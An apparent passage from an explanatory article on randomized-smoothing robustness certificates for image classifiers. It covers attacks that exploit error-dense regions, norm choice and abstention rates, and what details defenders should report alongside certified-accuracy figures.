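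A certified success probability is an average of this kind. It applies to samples drawn at random, so an attacker who picks the least noticeable ones loses the guarantee. With Gaussian noise, the attacker would gain little by picking, because all the samples are about equally far from the centre. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the length of the noise before clipping varies by only about 0.18 around 13.9 (own calculation).

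Dimitrov and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the 12.8% claim lacks. They took the middle point of each region found on a base network, limited its distance from the clean image, and measured the radius within which the smoothed classifier certified the wrong label. They excluded images where the attack needed a distance more than a third beyond the clean image's certified radius. For ordinary attack images, the wrong-label radius was on average only 16% to 48% as large as for the middle points. Regions full of errors in the base classifier thus led to stronger attacks on the smoothed one, at distances close to the radius it had certified.

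### What a defender should state

A figure such as "42% certified accuracy" can't be judged without its conditions. In the 2019 result, 42% of CIFAR-10 test images had a correct label and a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5, using noise of 0.25, 100,000 samples per image and a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. An attack contradicts this result only if it changes the smoothed classifier's prediction within a distance of 0.5 for more of these images than the error rate allows.

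The norm matters because attackers can choose a different one. An ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers a change of up to 2.7 brightness steps in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.4 steps on ImageNet (own calculations). Changing every value of an ImageNet image by one step therefore moves it outside the certified region, and a slight rotation or shift can too. *Position* adds that users need to know how far apart ordinary images in the dataset are, because a radius of 2 might contain many of them or none.

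Abstentions belong in the statement because a smoothed classifier gives no answer when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen et al.'s classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise this rate without leaving the certified radius. For an image with p_A = 0.99 and a radius of 0.58, a shift of 0.50 can reduce the true label's share of the vote to 63%. If all the other votes went to one wrong label, a classifier using 100 copies would then abstain about three times in four (own calculations), although the certificate would still be valid.

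*Position* warns that certificates could amount to security theatre if users take them for a general guarantee and neglect other protections. It accepts the reply that partial protection is better than none, so the disagreement is mostly about how defenders describe certificates. Stating these details with a certificate would remove much of the risk.

The owner should also say whether the deployed model is the smoothed classifier, because the certified radius doesn't apply to the base classifier alone. An owner might deploy the base classifier to save time, since smoothing is slower. In the 2019 tests, a prediction from 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture took 0.15 seconds, and computing a certificate took 110 seconds.
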